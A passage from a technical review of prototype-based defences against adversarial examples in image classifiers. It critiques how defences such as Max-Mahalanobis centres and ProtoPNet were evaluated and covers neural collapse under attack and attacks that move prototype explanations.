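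This check could not reveal a flaw in the untargeted attack, which is that moving features away from the right centre does not necessarily move them towards a wrong one. In the three-class example, the region closest to (10, 0) is a wedge that extends 60° on either side of the horizontal axis. An attacker starting from (10, 0) must move the features 8.66 to leave the wedge by the shortest route, or 17.3 by going straight up. Going right never works, even though the distance from the centre keeps growing. The gradient also gives the attack little guidance. The gradient of the squared distance with respect to the features is proportional to $\varphi(x)-c_y$, which for a well-trained network is just the small error left over from training and may point in any direction. SPSA used the same objective, so its agreement with PGD suggests only that the two attacks optimised a poor objective about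 equally well.

In their appendix, they recommend using the distance from the correct centre to lower the network's confidence. To make the network predict a wrong class, they recommend using the difference between the distances to the correct centre and the nearest wrong one. Robust accuracy counts wrong predictions, but they used the difference only in the C&W attack.

The C&W results make the 24.8% doubtful. The changes that the untargeted attack needed on the ResNet-32 had an average Euclidean length of 0.17, which is more than the 0.07 for ordinary training but far less than the 0.68 for the adversarially trained network with cross-entropy. Spread evenly over the image, a change of length 0.17 alters each value by less than one step out of 255. This does not contradict the 24.8%, because an average can hide a minority of images that are much harder to attack.

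On CIFAR-100, the same design correctly classified 21.9% of images under untargeted PGD-50 and 15.1% under targeted PGD-50. This result is even odder, because an untargeted attack succeeds if the image is classified as any of the 99 wrong classes, so it should have been the stronger of the two.

### What AutoAttack found

Croce and Hein tested one network of each kind and listed them alongside the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Aleksander Madry and colleagues, all with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

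| | Max-Mahalanobis centres | Max-Mahalanobis centres, adversarial training | Madry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-110 | ResNet-32 | WideResNet-34-10 |
| Clean accuracy | 93.52% | 80.89% | 87.14% |
| Claimed robust accuracy | 31.4% | 55.0% | 47.04% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 89.48% | 57.07% | 44.75% |
| Auto-PGD, logit ratio, targeted | 0.00% | 43.50% | 44.28% |
| FAB, targeted | 0.00% | 44.06% | 44.75% |
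| Square Attack | 35.82% | 49.73% | 53.10% |
| All four combined | 0.00% | 43.48% | 44.04% |

Without adversarial training, none of the 10,000 test images was still classified correctly after all the attacks. Yet Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy, which needs full access to the network, lowered accuracy by only about four points, while Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered it by 58. A gradient-free attack outperforming a gradient-based one is a standard sign of gradient masking.

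The cross-entropy attack failed because of the form of the loss. Suppose each class's score is minus the squared distance from an image's features to that class's centre. If the features sit on the correct centre, that class scores 0 and the other nine score $-14.9^2\approx-222$. Each wrong class then has a probability of about $e^{-222}$, or $10^{-96}$. The smallest positive number in the usual single-precision format is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores zero and the cross-entropy gradient vanishes, as it does for any extremely confident prediction.

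The features would have to move about a quarter of the way to a wrong centre before that centre's probability became large enough to store. The attack probably succeeded only on images whose features started well away from their own centre.

The attack on the logit ratio avoids this because it contains no exponentials. For a target class $t$, the top of the ratio is the difference between two scores. Since the centres have equal lengths, the difference simplifies to

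$$\|\varphi(x)-c_y\|_2^2-\|\varphi(x)-c_t\|_2^2=2\,\langle\varphi(x),\,c_t-c_y\rangle .$$

Its gradient with respect to the features is $2(c_t-c_y)$ everywhere, even at the correct centre, and points from that centre to the target centre. FAB also uses differences between scores, and it too caused every image to be misclassified.

Pang and colleagues were right to distrust the cross-entropy. Their attack on distances reduced the accuracy of a network of the same design to 31.4%, whereas attacking the cross-entropy would have given 89.48%. The distance attack still missed adversarial examples for nearly a third of the test images.

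Fixed centres do seem to help against random noise. When Pang and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every pixel value, accuracy was 69.3% with Max-Mahalanobis centres and 52.0% with cross-entropy. Random noise doesn't depend on gradients, so gradient masking cannot have inflated these figures. Noise of this strength changes an image by a Euclidean distance of about 2.8, roughly 16 times the average change that C&W needed to fool the same network. The network therefore tolerates random changes much larger than those that fool it when an attacker chooses the direction.

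### The second evaluation

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested thirteen published defences, including Max-Mahalanobis centres, and circumvented them all. They found that an attack built for ordinary networks did not search well on a network trained with this different loss. The largest scores were near 0 and the rest near −200, close to what the geometry predicts. Shrinking the scores strengthened the attack only a little, reducing accuracy from 24% to 18%, so rounding was only part of the problem. When they attacked the distances to the wrong centres directly, trying every class, accuracy fell below 0.5% at a budget of 0.031.

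Tramèr and colleagues write that the defence had no analysis of adaptive attacks. This seems to conflict with Pang and colleagues' paper, which describes several, including a targeted version that uses essentially the same distance as Tramèr and colleagues' attack. The main difference may be that Tramèr and colleagues tried every wrong class for each image and counted it as misclassified if any attempt worked. The two papers disagree only about how thorough the original tests were. Tramèr and colleagues also contacted the inventors of all thirteen defences. One group did not reply, and the rest acknowledged that the attacks worked.

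### The adversarially trained version

The network with both Max-Mahalanobis centres and adversarial training lost 11.5 points under AutoAttack, compared with 3 for Madry and colleagues' network. It reached 43.48%, slightly below their 44.04%. This is weak evidence against the centres because the two networks are very different in size. Madry and colleagues used a WideResNet-34-10, which has ten times the usual number of channels per layer, and larger networks often gain more from adversarial training. The network with the centres is a ResNet-32, so nearly matching the larger network is a good result for its size, though its clean accuracy is also about six points lower.

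A fairer comparison would be with the ResNet-32 that Pang and colleagues adversarially trained with cross-entropy. It scored 53.9% under their own attacks, 1.1 points less than the version with centres. Croce and Hein did not list a result for it. If it lost about 3 points under AutoAttack, as Madry and colleagues' network did, it would score well above the version with centres. That is a guess, but the claimed gain of 1.1 points is weak evidence when the attacks used to measure it overestimated the robust accuracy of one of the two networks by 11.5 points.

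The largest claimed gain was for networks trained on targeted attacks, at a budget of 16/255. Accuracy under untargeted PGD-50 was 45.1% with Max-Mahalanobis centres and 16.0% with cross-entropy. But the network with centres had scored only 53.5% at 8/255, so doubling the budget lowered its accuracy by just 8.4 points, compared with 31.8 for cross-entropy. Given the flaw in the untargeted attack, the small drop is more likely due to the attack's search stalling than to the network being robust to the larger budget.

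### Later prototypes without adversarial training

Serban, Poll and Visser (2021), in *Deep Repulsive Prototypes for Adversarial Robustness*, note that the Max-Mahalanobis defence had proved ineffective, but keep its main principle of placing the prototypes before training. They find the positions by gradient descent on a loss that falls as the prototypes move apart. This loss has no lower bound, so the final spacing depends on how long the descent runs. They then train a ResNet-18 to map clean images to the prototypes, which for CIFAR-10 lie in a 100-dimensional space.

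The training loss is printed as $(1-d)^2$, where $d$ is the distance between an image's features and its prototype. Taken literally, this loss is smallest when the features are at a distance of 1 from the prototype. It makes more sense if $d$ is a similarity, such as the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

Serban and colleagues reported 92.0% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, 51.3% under PGD-20 and 48.4% under PGD-100, both with a budget of 8/255. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding figures were 71.7%, 20.5% and 20.0%. They described these results as competitive with adversarial training. They also expected the network to resist larger budgets because the prototypes were further apart than the budget. However, the two distances are not comparable, because the prototypes are in feature space and the budget applies to the image.

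The network kept more than 60% of its robust accuracy when the budget doubled, and lost accuracy more slowly than an adversarially trained network. Pang and colleagues' networks with fixed centres also declined suspiciously slowly, so the slow decline could come from a weakness in the attack. The results also depended heavily on the number of dimensions, which is another reason for caution. After 100 epochs, networks with 100 and 200 dimensions had almost the same clean accuracy, 91.0% and 91.1%, but their accuracy under PGD-20 was 48.7% and 38.7%.

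The only other attack they ran transferred adversarial images from an ordinary ResNet-18, and it left 72.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They concluded from the higher figure that the defence did not obfuscate gradients, and argued that there was no reason to expect it to, since it neither adds randomness nor transforms the input. The Max-Mahalanobis network did neither, yet its cross-entropy gradients still vanished. Prototype Conformity Loss had also passed the transfer test before AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 0.28%.

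Serban and colleagues' formula for PGD suggests that it maximised the training loss. If so, it had the same flaw as Pang and colleagues' untargeted attack. Serban and colleagues did not run AutoAttack or target each wrong prototype in turn, although these were the attacks that had defeated the earlier defence. The evaluations by Croce and Hein and by Tramèr and colleagues came too early to include Serban and colleagues' defence, and the 48.4% figure comes from their own tests of it.

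Fostiropoulos and Itti (2022), in *Supervised Contrastive Prototype Learning*, returned to prototypes that the network learns during training, allowing several per class. Their loss pulls an image's features towards the closest prototype of its own class and away from prototypes of other classes, and a separate term controls the size of the prototypes. At test time, an image is assigned the class of its closest prototype. They argue that ordinary classifiers are fragile partly because the final layer has only as many outputs as there are classes, and that a prototype layer with more dimensions gives stronger guarantees. But Serban and colleagues saw a drop from 48.7% to 38.7% when they doubled the dimensions, which counts against this as a general rule.

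The loss belongs to the family that Pang and colleagues criticised in 2019. It compares similarities inside an exponential, so once the features are sufficiently more similar to the right prototype than to the others, the loss does little to move them closer to it. In principle it can also produce the very confident predictions that make cross-entropy gradients vanish.

Fostiropoulos and Itti ran their own tests against FGSM, BIM, PGD and AutoAttack, a much better selection than Serban and colleagues'. They claim higher robustness than other contrastive and prototype methods. But they compared the methods without adversarial training, leaving out attacked images even for rivals that normally use them, such as one based on triplet loss. This is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of the loss, but leading such a comparison is weak evidence of robustness. The Max-Mahalanobis network would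 have led most of them in 2019, and its robust accuracy was zero.

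## Do clean prototypes still describe attacked inputs? Measurements of feature geometry

Tests with AutoAttack measured how many images an attacker could push out of their class in networks with Prototype Conformity Loss or Max-Mahalanobis centres, but not where the features of those images moved. Researchers have since measured this, mostly in networks trained without a prototype loss, whose features still cluster around class centres. In ordinary networks, an attack rotates the features almost to the direction of another class's centre, whereas after adversarial training they stay near their own centre, at least for training images.

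### Three ways for a prototype to hold

The claim that a prototype "holds" under attack can mean three different things:

- The prototype itself stays the same. This is always true of a stored prototype at test time, because the attacker changes the image and not the network.
- The attacked features stay closer to the prototype of their true class than to any other. Under the nearest-prototype rule, this is what robust accuracy measures.
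- The mean of a class's attacked features matches the mean of its clean features.

Suppose the cat prototype is at (0, 0) and the dog prototype is at (10, 0). Four cat photographs have clean features at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), so their mean is the cat prototype. The table shows how three attacks could change these features.

| Attack | Attacked features | Their mean | Cats classified as dogs |
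|---|---|---|---|
| Push outwards | (6, 0), (−6, 0), (0, 6), (0, −6) | (0, 0) | 1 of 4 |
| Shift by 3 | (4, 0), (2, 0), (3, 1), (3, −1) | (3, 0) | 0 of 4 |
| Shift by 10 | (11, 0), (9, 0), (10, 1), (10, −1) | (10, 0) | 4 of 4 |

The outward push doesn't move the mean but causes an error, while the shift by 3 moves the mean and causes none. The shift by 10 is the most misleading, because if the same attack also sends the dogs to the cat prototype, the two attacked means lie on the same two points as the clean ones, but every prediction is wrong. On a plot, you could see this only from the labels.

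### Neural collapse

People often keep training a network after it already classifies almost every training image correctly, because the cross-entropy can still fall. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, followed three types of network through this late phase on seven image datasets. They found four changes, which they named neural collapse:

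- The features of each training image approach the mean of their class.
- The class means, measured from the overall mean, approach equal lengths and the widest possible equal angles, which are 96.4° for ten classes. This arrangement is called a regular simplex.
- The final layer's weight vector for each class lines up with the class mean.
- The network's predictions come to match the nearest-prototype rule, with the class means as prototypes.

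Pang and colleagues fixed their Max-Mahalanobis centres in this same simplex before training. Ordinary networks drift towards it under plain cross-entropy.

Papyan and colleagues measured compactness by

$$\frac{1}{K}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_W\,\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big),$$

where $K$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of features within classes, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means, and † marks a pseudoinverse, which stands in for the inverse when a matrix has none. Unlike centre loss, this measure does not change when the network rescales its features.

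Features seem to cluster around their class centres without a separate loss term to pull them there. Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, proved that in a simplified three-layer network, the features of each class nearly collapse to a single point wherever the training loss and its gradient are both small. Larger networks approach this state but do not quite reach it, and *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) points out that standard training does not enforce it.

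This makes ordinary networks a good test of the idea behind centre loss. Their classes are compact and well separated, and they have no added loss term that could have disturbed the gradients. They are also fragile. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that AutoAttack reduces nearly all models without robust training to below 10% accuracy.

A defender of centre loss could object that the collapse happens on training images, while robust accuracy is measured on test images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) did find that the test features of a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 failed to collapse. In several settings, more collapse on the training images was associated with worse test performance. A fair test therefore has to attack the training images, whose features are compact.

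### The claim that collapse brings robustness

Papyan and colleagues believed that neural collapse makes networks more robust. They tested 100 images per network with DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction. They then divided the length of each change by the length of the image. This ratio rose by a median of 0.0252 between the first epoch without training errors and the last. The mean gain was 0.2452, almost ten times as large, so a few networks must have improved far more than the rest.

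The gain is weak evidence that collapse protects a network. DeepFool finds a change to the input that fools the network, but not necessarily the smallest one, so a higher figure could mean that the decision boundary moved away or that DeepFool searched less well. Other things also changed during those epochs, such as the test accuracy of most of the networks, which rose, so the timing cannot show which change was responsible. Even if the gain is real, it is only relative to the same network earlier in training, and the network could still fail at the usual perturbation sizes.

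### Where the attacked features go in an ordinary network

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, trained a VGG11 and a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 400 epochs, long enough for the features to collapse. They then attacked the training images with ten-step PGD, using an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 or an ℓ2 budget of about 0.5. They found similar results on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

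The untargeted attack changed the prediction for every training image that the network had classified correctly. When Su and colleagues grouped the attacked features by true class, the classes were no longer compact, and their means no longer formed a simplex or any other recognisable pattern.

Su and colleagues found that adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 to every input value had almost no effect, even though such noise typically changes an image as much as the largest perturbation the ℓ∞ budget allows. The damage therefore came from the direction the attacker chose rather than the size of the change.

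The pattern partly returned when Su and colleagues grouped the attacked features by predicted class, so that a cat image the network now classified as a dog counted as a dog. The mean of each new group pointed in nearly the same direction as the clean mean of that class. They call this "cluster leaping". For scale, they compare a deviation of 0.2 radians (11.4°) with the 96.4° between classes.

An untargeted attack only lowers the probability of the true class. The prediction changes from "cat" to "dog" about halfway between the two class directions, roughly 48° from each, so features that end up close to the dog direction have moved much further than necessary. At 8/255, PGD evidently had plenty of budget left after crossing the boundary. With smaller budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, the clean pattern broke down less.

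Untargeted attacks put very different numbers of images into each class, which distorts the measurements. Su and colleagues therefore also ran targeted attacks that pushed each class towards the next one on the list, and the last towards the first. All of these attacks succeeded. The angles between the means of the attacked classes were again equal and as wide as possible, and each mean lined up with the clean mean of its target class. This is the shift by 10 from the cat and dog example, with ten classes instead of two.

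The match is close only in direction. On CIFAR-10, the attacked means had unequal lengths, and attacked features were more scattered around their means than clean features were around theirs. Su and colleagues write in their introduction that attacked points lie "almost exactly" on the target's class mean, a stronger claim than these measurements support. These differences could help a detector like Wan and colleagues', but it would have the same weakness against an attacker who knows about it.

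In an ordinary network, an attack leaves the stored class means unchanged but moves features away from the mean of their true class, and the class means of the attacked features no longer match the clean ones. The clean features were compact and well separated, but this was not enough to protect even the training images.

### After adversarial training

Su and colleagues also trained the same two designs adversarially until they classified every training image correctly, both clean and attacked. This time the attacked features gathered around the mean of their true class, though less tightly than the clean ones, and the attacked means formed a simplex too. To compare the two simplices, Su and colleagues averaged the angle between each clean class mean and its attacked counterpart,

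$$\frac1K\sum_{c}\arccos\,\langle\tilde\mu_c,\tilde\mu'_c\rangle ,$$

where $\tilde\mu_c$ is the centred mean of class $c$ scaled to length 1, and $\tilde\mu'_c$ is the same for the attacked images. The angle grew early in training, as clean clusters formed and attacks began to pull features out of them. It then fell to almost zero.

The nearest-prototype rule with these class means also resisted the attacks. Su and colleagues designed the attacks against the network's final layer, but after collapse that layer and the nearest-prototype rule agree on nearly every training image, so an attack on one is close to an attack on the other.

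The result does not hold for new images. On the test set, the attacked features of adversarially trained networks did not form a simplex, and robust accuracy was below 40%. Even clean test features collapsed less than those of ordinary networks. The clean means therefore describe attacked training images much better than attacked unseen images, which a defence needs to handle.

The aligned means may result from the network's robustness rather than cause it. Collapse appears when a network fits its training images very closely, and in adversarial training those are the attacked images, so their features should collapse for the same reason that clean features do in an ordinary network. Wu and Mondelli's proof supports this only by analogy, because it covers a fixed training set, while adversarial examples change whenever the weights do.

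The alignment is also nearly equivalent to robustness on those images. If the attacked features of every cat lie near the cat mean and far from the other means, the nearest-prototype rule classifies them correctly by definition. The alignment does not explain how the network keeps the features there.

TRADES, another form of robust training, gives more direct evidence. It uses the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big),$$

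where $x'$ is an attacked version of $x$, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the predicted probabilities change under the attack. Su and colleagues set $\beta=6$ and trained until both terms were close to zero. The resulting networks were robust, but their features were about ten times less collapsed than after ordinary adversarial training, by the same kind of measure, and the class means did not approach a simplex. A network can therefore be robust without aligned, collapsed classes.

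Su and colleagues only observed what different kinds of training produced, so their results don't show that aligned centres cause robustness. Showing that would require imposing the alignment in another way and then measuring accuracy on test images under strong attacks.

### Early and late layers

Su and colleagues repeated the measurements at several depths. In ordinary networks, the attacked features were as compact as the clean ones in the early layers and differed only in later layers. This is consistent with the network gradually amplifying the attack. If each of five stages doubles the distance between a clean image's features and the attacked ones, the final features are 32 times as far apart as the images were.

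Su and colleagues then built a nearest-prototype classifier from the class means of an early layer. It classified about 40% of the attacked images correctly in both the training and test sets, although the full network got almost none of them right. The corresponding classifiers from adversarially trained networks scored lower, but Su and colleagues note that the figures aren't comparable because the two sets of attacked images came from different networks.

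The 40% also does not show that the early layers would resist an attacker. Su and colleagues made the attacked images to fool the whole network, not the early-layer classifier, so this is a transfer test, which even Prototype Conformity Loss passed. An adaptive test would run PGD on the distances to the early-layer means.

*Feature Averaging* offers a partial explanation of why ordinary networks are so sensitive. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved, in a simplified setting, that gradient descent tends to make each hidden neuron's weights an average of several cluster centres in the data, even though it could have learned each cluster separately. An attacker can then lower the neuron's output by moving the image against this average.

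This helps the attacker because a smaller change to the image can bring a neuron's response to zero. Suppose a class has nine clusters whose centres are at right angles to one another and have length $s$. A neuron that has learned only one of them responds to an image at that centre with $s^2$, and the attacker needs a change of length $s$ to bring the response to zero. A neuron whose weights are the sum of all nine centres gives the same response, but its weight vector is three times as long, so a change of length $s/3$ is enough. With $k$ clusters, the attacker needs only $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the distance needed for the single-cluster neuron.

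Li, Pan and colleagues also found feature averaging in experiments on synthetic data, MNIST and CIFAR-10, and suggest that more detailed supervision could improve robustness. If they are right, pulling a varied class towards a single centre does nothing to keep the clusters within that class apart.

### The same clean features with different robustness

*CÆNL* (Alqithami, 2026) constructs an example in which the clean features are identical and only the robustness differs. Each "image" is two numbers, $u$ and $v$, between 0 and 1. The first class has images at (0.25, 0.4) and (0.25, 0.6), and the second at (0.75, 0.4) and (0.75, 0.6). The first feature is $0.98\,(2-4u)$, the second is $0.2\,(10v-5)$, and the predicted class depends on whether the first feature is positive.

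The clean features are then (0.98, ±0.2) for the first class and (−0.98, ±0.2) for the second. The boundary is at $u=0.5$, so an attacker has to change $u$ by 0.25.

Alqithami then adds narrow spikes to the first feature, immediately to the right of $u=0.25$ and $u=0.75$. Each spike is zero at the images and large enough at its peak to reverse the sign of the feature. If the peaks are 0.01 away from the images, increasing $u$ by 0.01 flips all four predictions. The clean features, class means, cross-entropy and clean accuracy do not change, and the peaks can be arbitrarily close to the images.

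The feature margin is about 0.885 with or without the spikes. The spikes raise the Lipschitz constant from about 3.9 to about 200, so the prediction is guaranteed to stay the same only for input changes up to 0.004, instead of about 0.23. They change predictions for nearby inputs without changing the clean features, whereas the earlier tanh example made the clean features more compact without changing any predictions. Clean measurements alone therefore cannot establish robustness.

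The construction proves only that such a network can exist, and Alqithami concedes that it does not identify what goes wrong in trained ones. Alqithami also tested networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes with a penalty on the ratio of the spread within classes to the spread between them. The penalty is computed after all the feature vectors are scaled to length 1, so the network cannot satisfy it by rescaling them. Accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was close to zero. But the test was mild, because the penalty disappears once the ratio is 10% below its starting value.

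### How far the features move and how often the network fails

In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) measured how attacks moved features in 48 small MNIST networks. Three were trained normally, and the other 45 were trained against one of three single-step attacks at one of five budgets. For each network, they divided the average distance between clean and attacked features by the typical distance between two clean images. They also counted how often an attacked image's ten nearest clean neighbours still included its own clean version.

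They report that the same defences can rank in opposite orders on accuracy and on geometry. The networks trained on what they call the ℓ∞ attack lost the least accuracy under their own training attack. But averaged over all three attacks, their features moved 0.095, 0.153 and 0.233 of the typical distance at the three largest budgets, the furthest of any adversarially trained group. At the largest budget, only 30% of their attacked images still had the clean version among the ten neighbours.

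Most of this conflict probably comes from differences between the attacks. The ℓ∞ attack in this study divides the gradient by its largest entry, so only the pixel with the largest gradient changes by the full budget, whereas FGSM changes every pixel by that much. At the same nominal budget, an ordinary network lost 23.2 percentage points of accuracy under FGSM and 5.5 under the ℓ∞ attack. The networks trained on the ℓ∞ attack had an easier test, as Ismalej and colleagues acknowledge.

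When all the networks faced FGSM at the largest budget, the two rankings agreed:

| Training | Accuracy lost under FGSM | Feature movement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6 points | 0.414 |
| On the ℓ∞ attack | 72.1 points | 0.300 |
| On FGSM | 32.6 points | 0.206 |

The two measures are still not proportional. Training on the ℓ∞ attack reduced the movement by 28% but the accuracy loss by only 16%. This makes sense because the average movement ignores direction. In the cat and dog example, moving a cat's features by 6 matters only if they move towards the dogs' features.

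These results come from small networks and weak attacks, and the main measurements come from a three-dimensional map of the features. The researchers built the map by linking each clean image to its attacked version, which may have placed the two closer together than they are in the original feature space.

### The simplex as a defence

Researchers still disagree on whether the simplex is worth imposing. *3D-ANC* (2025) uses equally spaced class centres to defend networks that recognise three-dimensional point clouds, arguing that this spacing separates the features of different classes better. *CCAR* (2026) describes the simplex as spreading information across all the feature dimensions, and instead proposes giving classes separate blocks of dimensions, with nearly empty regions between them to absorb an attack. Both arguments are about how clean features are arranged, and Alqithami's example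 shows that this arrangement is not enough on its own.

*Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) combines the simplex with adversarial training for datasets in which some classes have far fewer images than others. It penalises final-layer weights that stray from equal lengths and angles, and claims that a wider minimum angle directly implies a larger certifiable margin. For changes to the image, this can hold only if the feature map does not stretch distances more as the angle widens. A simplex is easier to justify here than on balanced data, because ordinary training can leave rare classes crowded together.

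On balanced data such as CIFAR-10, ordinary training already produces something close to the simplex, so there is less to gain from imposing it. Serban and colleagues accept that networks with very compact classes remain vulnerable. One such network was the Max-Mahalanobis network, which had a simplex by design.

An observation in *Towards Robust Fine-grained Recognition by Maximal Separation of Discriminative Features* (2020) seems to contradict the leaps that Su and colleagues found. The paper, which uses prototypes for parts of an image, reports that attacked features became less similar to the right prototypes but did not cross over to others. However, its illustrations show failed attacks, and the features of an image that is still classified correctly should stay near the right prototypes.

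## Part-prototype networks: whether explanations survive an attack

A part-prototype network has several prototypes per class, each representing a part of an object, such as a bird's head, rather than a whole class like most of the prototypes so far. The network uses them both to make its decisions and to explain them, so an attacker can target either the decision or the explanation. In tests on bird photographs, tiny changes to the image moved a prototype's match to the wrong part of the bird, even when the network still named the right species. Adversarial training made this harder but did not prevent it.

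### How ProtoPNet classifies an image

Chaofan Chen and colleagues introduced ProtoPNet, the best-known network of this kind, in *This Looks Like That* (2018). Its feature map produces a grid of feature vectors, one for each patch of the image, instead of a single vector. ProtoPNet measures the distance $d$ between each of these vectors and each prototype, and converts it to a similarity score:

$$s=\log\frac{d+1}{d+\kappa},$$

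where $\kappa$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The score is 0.69 at a distance of 1, 2.4 at 0.1 and 4 at about 0.019. (Some descriptions, such as *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020), use the squared distance.) For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest score anywhere in the image. A final layer multiplies these scores by learned weights and adds them up for each class.

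Late in training, ProtoPNet moves each prototype onto the nearest patch from a training image of the same class, so every prototype can be shown as a picture of that patch. To explain a prediction, it shows a prototype's picture next to the patch of the input image that matched it. A user can then read the explanation as "this head looks like that head".

Like the losses for whole-class prototypes, the training loss encourages compactness and separation but does not limit the Lipschitz constant. Later variants measure similarity in other ways, but *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) describes them all as still taking the maximum over patches and then applying a linear layer. Taking the maximum helps an attacker, because changing one patch can be enough to activate a prototype.

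### Moving a match from the head to the stomach

The explanation is useful only if the network's similarity scores match what looks similar to its user. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, split this into two requirements. Patches that the network scores as similar should look similar to a person, and patches that look similar to a person should get similar scores. They found violations of both.

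For the first, they trained three ProtoPNets on CUB-200-2011, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, with ten prototypes per species. They took a correctly classified photograph and a prototype that matched a sensible place, such as a head prototype on the bird's head. They then used PGD to move the match elsewhere. If $S$ is the set of patches where the prototype originally matched, $S'$ the set where the attacker wants it to match, and $s_k$ the similarity at patch $k$, the attack solves

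$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{|S'|}\sum_{k\in S'}s_k(x+\delta)-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{k\in S}s_k(x+\delta).$$

The attack had a budget of 8/255, took 40 steps of 2/255, and changed only the relevant parts of the photograph. In one example, the head prototype matched the bird's stomach after the attack, with a higher score than its original match on the head. The network still classified the bird correctly in all the examples shown, so checking the prediction would not have revealed the attack.

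Hoffmann and colleagues tested the attack on 200 correctly classified photographs per network. They tried the five best-matching prototypes for each photograph and counted a success if any of the five scored higher at the new place than at the old one. The attack succeeded on 99.5% of photographs for the ResNet-18 version and 93.0% for the ResNet-34 version. The rate may be lower with only one prototype per photograph, but an attacker can pick the prototype that moves most easily.

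### Compression artefacts

In the second experiment, which involved no attacker, Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the photographs of 100 randomly chosen species as low-quality JPEGs and left those of the other 100 unchanged. This difference could arise by accident if the photographs came from different sources. They then trained a network on the mixture and compared its scores for compressed and uncompressed versions of the same test photograph, which look almost identical to a person.

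Without the compression, the similarity scores dropped sharply and different prototypes often scored highest. The ResNet-18 version's accuracy fell from 80.19%, when the test photographs had the same pattern of compression as the training set, to 44.75% when none of them had any extra compression. Only half the species had their photographs changed between the two tests. If both halves were equally accurate in the first test, accuracy on the changed half must have fallen from about 80% to about 9%.

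The 80.19% is also higher than the 75.75% the same design reached on ordinary data. The compression artefacts probably helped by narrowing the possible species to 100. But the explanation still showed matching bird parts and didn't indicate that the match depended on the artefacts. This is arguably the more worrying of the two results, because it can happen without anyone trying to deceive the network, such as when a hospital buys a new scanner.

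Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that things can be similar in feature space without looking similar to a person. They urged caution but did not dispute that prototype explanations are often useful. People can easily spot a head matched to a stomach, but they are less likely to notice a bad match in a medical scan.

### Attempts at repair

Hoffmann and colleagues tried a remedy for each problem. Adding random JPEG compression to the training photographs of all species almost closed the accuracy gap. The ResNet-18 version then scored 74.70% on the partly compressed test set and 76.32% on the original one. The similarity scores also became steadier, though not completely stable.

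Against the attack they used adversarial training with single-step FGSM examples.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Photographs with a moved match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 75.8% | 0.0% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 56.3% | 15.8% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-34 | Ordinary | 79.6% | 0.0% | 93.0% |
| ResNet-34 | Adversarial | 58.8% | 24.2% | 27.0% |

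The repair was only partial, because the attack still moved a match in about three photographs out of ten, and it caused a large drop in clean accuracy, of about 20 points.

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, note that the similarity scores come from a late layer, where each feature vector can depend on pixels well outside the patch that the explanation highlights. The patch can therefore mislead even on a clean image. They propose a way to measure this misalignment and a method to compensate for it, and report that the method works on existing models.

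*Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) introduced a stability score, the share of prototypes that match the same body part before and after a perturbation. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) reports stability scores 11 to 24 points above earlier methods on four network designs. But it describes the perturbation as noise, and Su and colleagues' tests showed that noise is much easier to withstand than an attack.

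### AudioProtoPNet and its attack

*Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues, 2025) tests whether more recent adversarial training protects prototypes better. It uses AudioProtoPNet, which identifies birds from a spectrogram, an image of a sound's energy at each pitch over time. The network turns five seconds of sound into an 8×19 grid of feature vectors and compares them with 20 prototypes per species by cosine similarity.

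The training data came from Xeno-Canto, a public collection of recordings that usually feature one clearly audible bird. The seven test sets came from BirdSet, a benchmark of continuous recordings from fixed microphones in places such as the Amazon and Hawaii. Each set has between 21 and 132 species, often singing over one another. Heinrich and colleagues measured performance with class mean average precision (cmAP), which is high if the clips that contain a species rank near the top when sorted by the network's confidence in that species.

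The attack picks a prototype $t$ at random and changes the spectrogram so that at least one feature vector points in the same direction. With $\varphi_k(x)$ for the vector at position $k$, it minimises

$$D(x)=\min_k\Big(1-\max\big(0,\cos(\varphi_k(x),t)\big)\Big).$$

It ran PGD for ten steps of size $\varepsilon/5$ from one random start. The spectrograms are standardised, so $\varepsilon=0.1$ appears to mean a tenth of a standard deviation and is not comparable with $\varepsilon=8/255$ on an image.

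### Three scores for one attack

Let $A$ and $A'$ be the cmAP before and after the attack, and $D$ and $D'$ the distance to the target prototype before and after. Leaving out tiny constants that prevent division by zero, the three scores are

$$\text{PRS}=e^{\,1-A/A'},\qquad \text{DRS}=e^{\,1-D/D'},\qquad \text{TARS}=\frac{2\cdot\text{PRS}\cdot\text{DRS}}{\text{PRS}+\text{DRS}},$$

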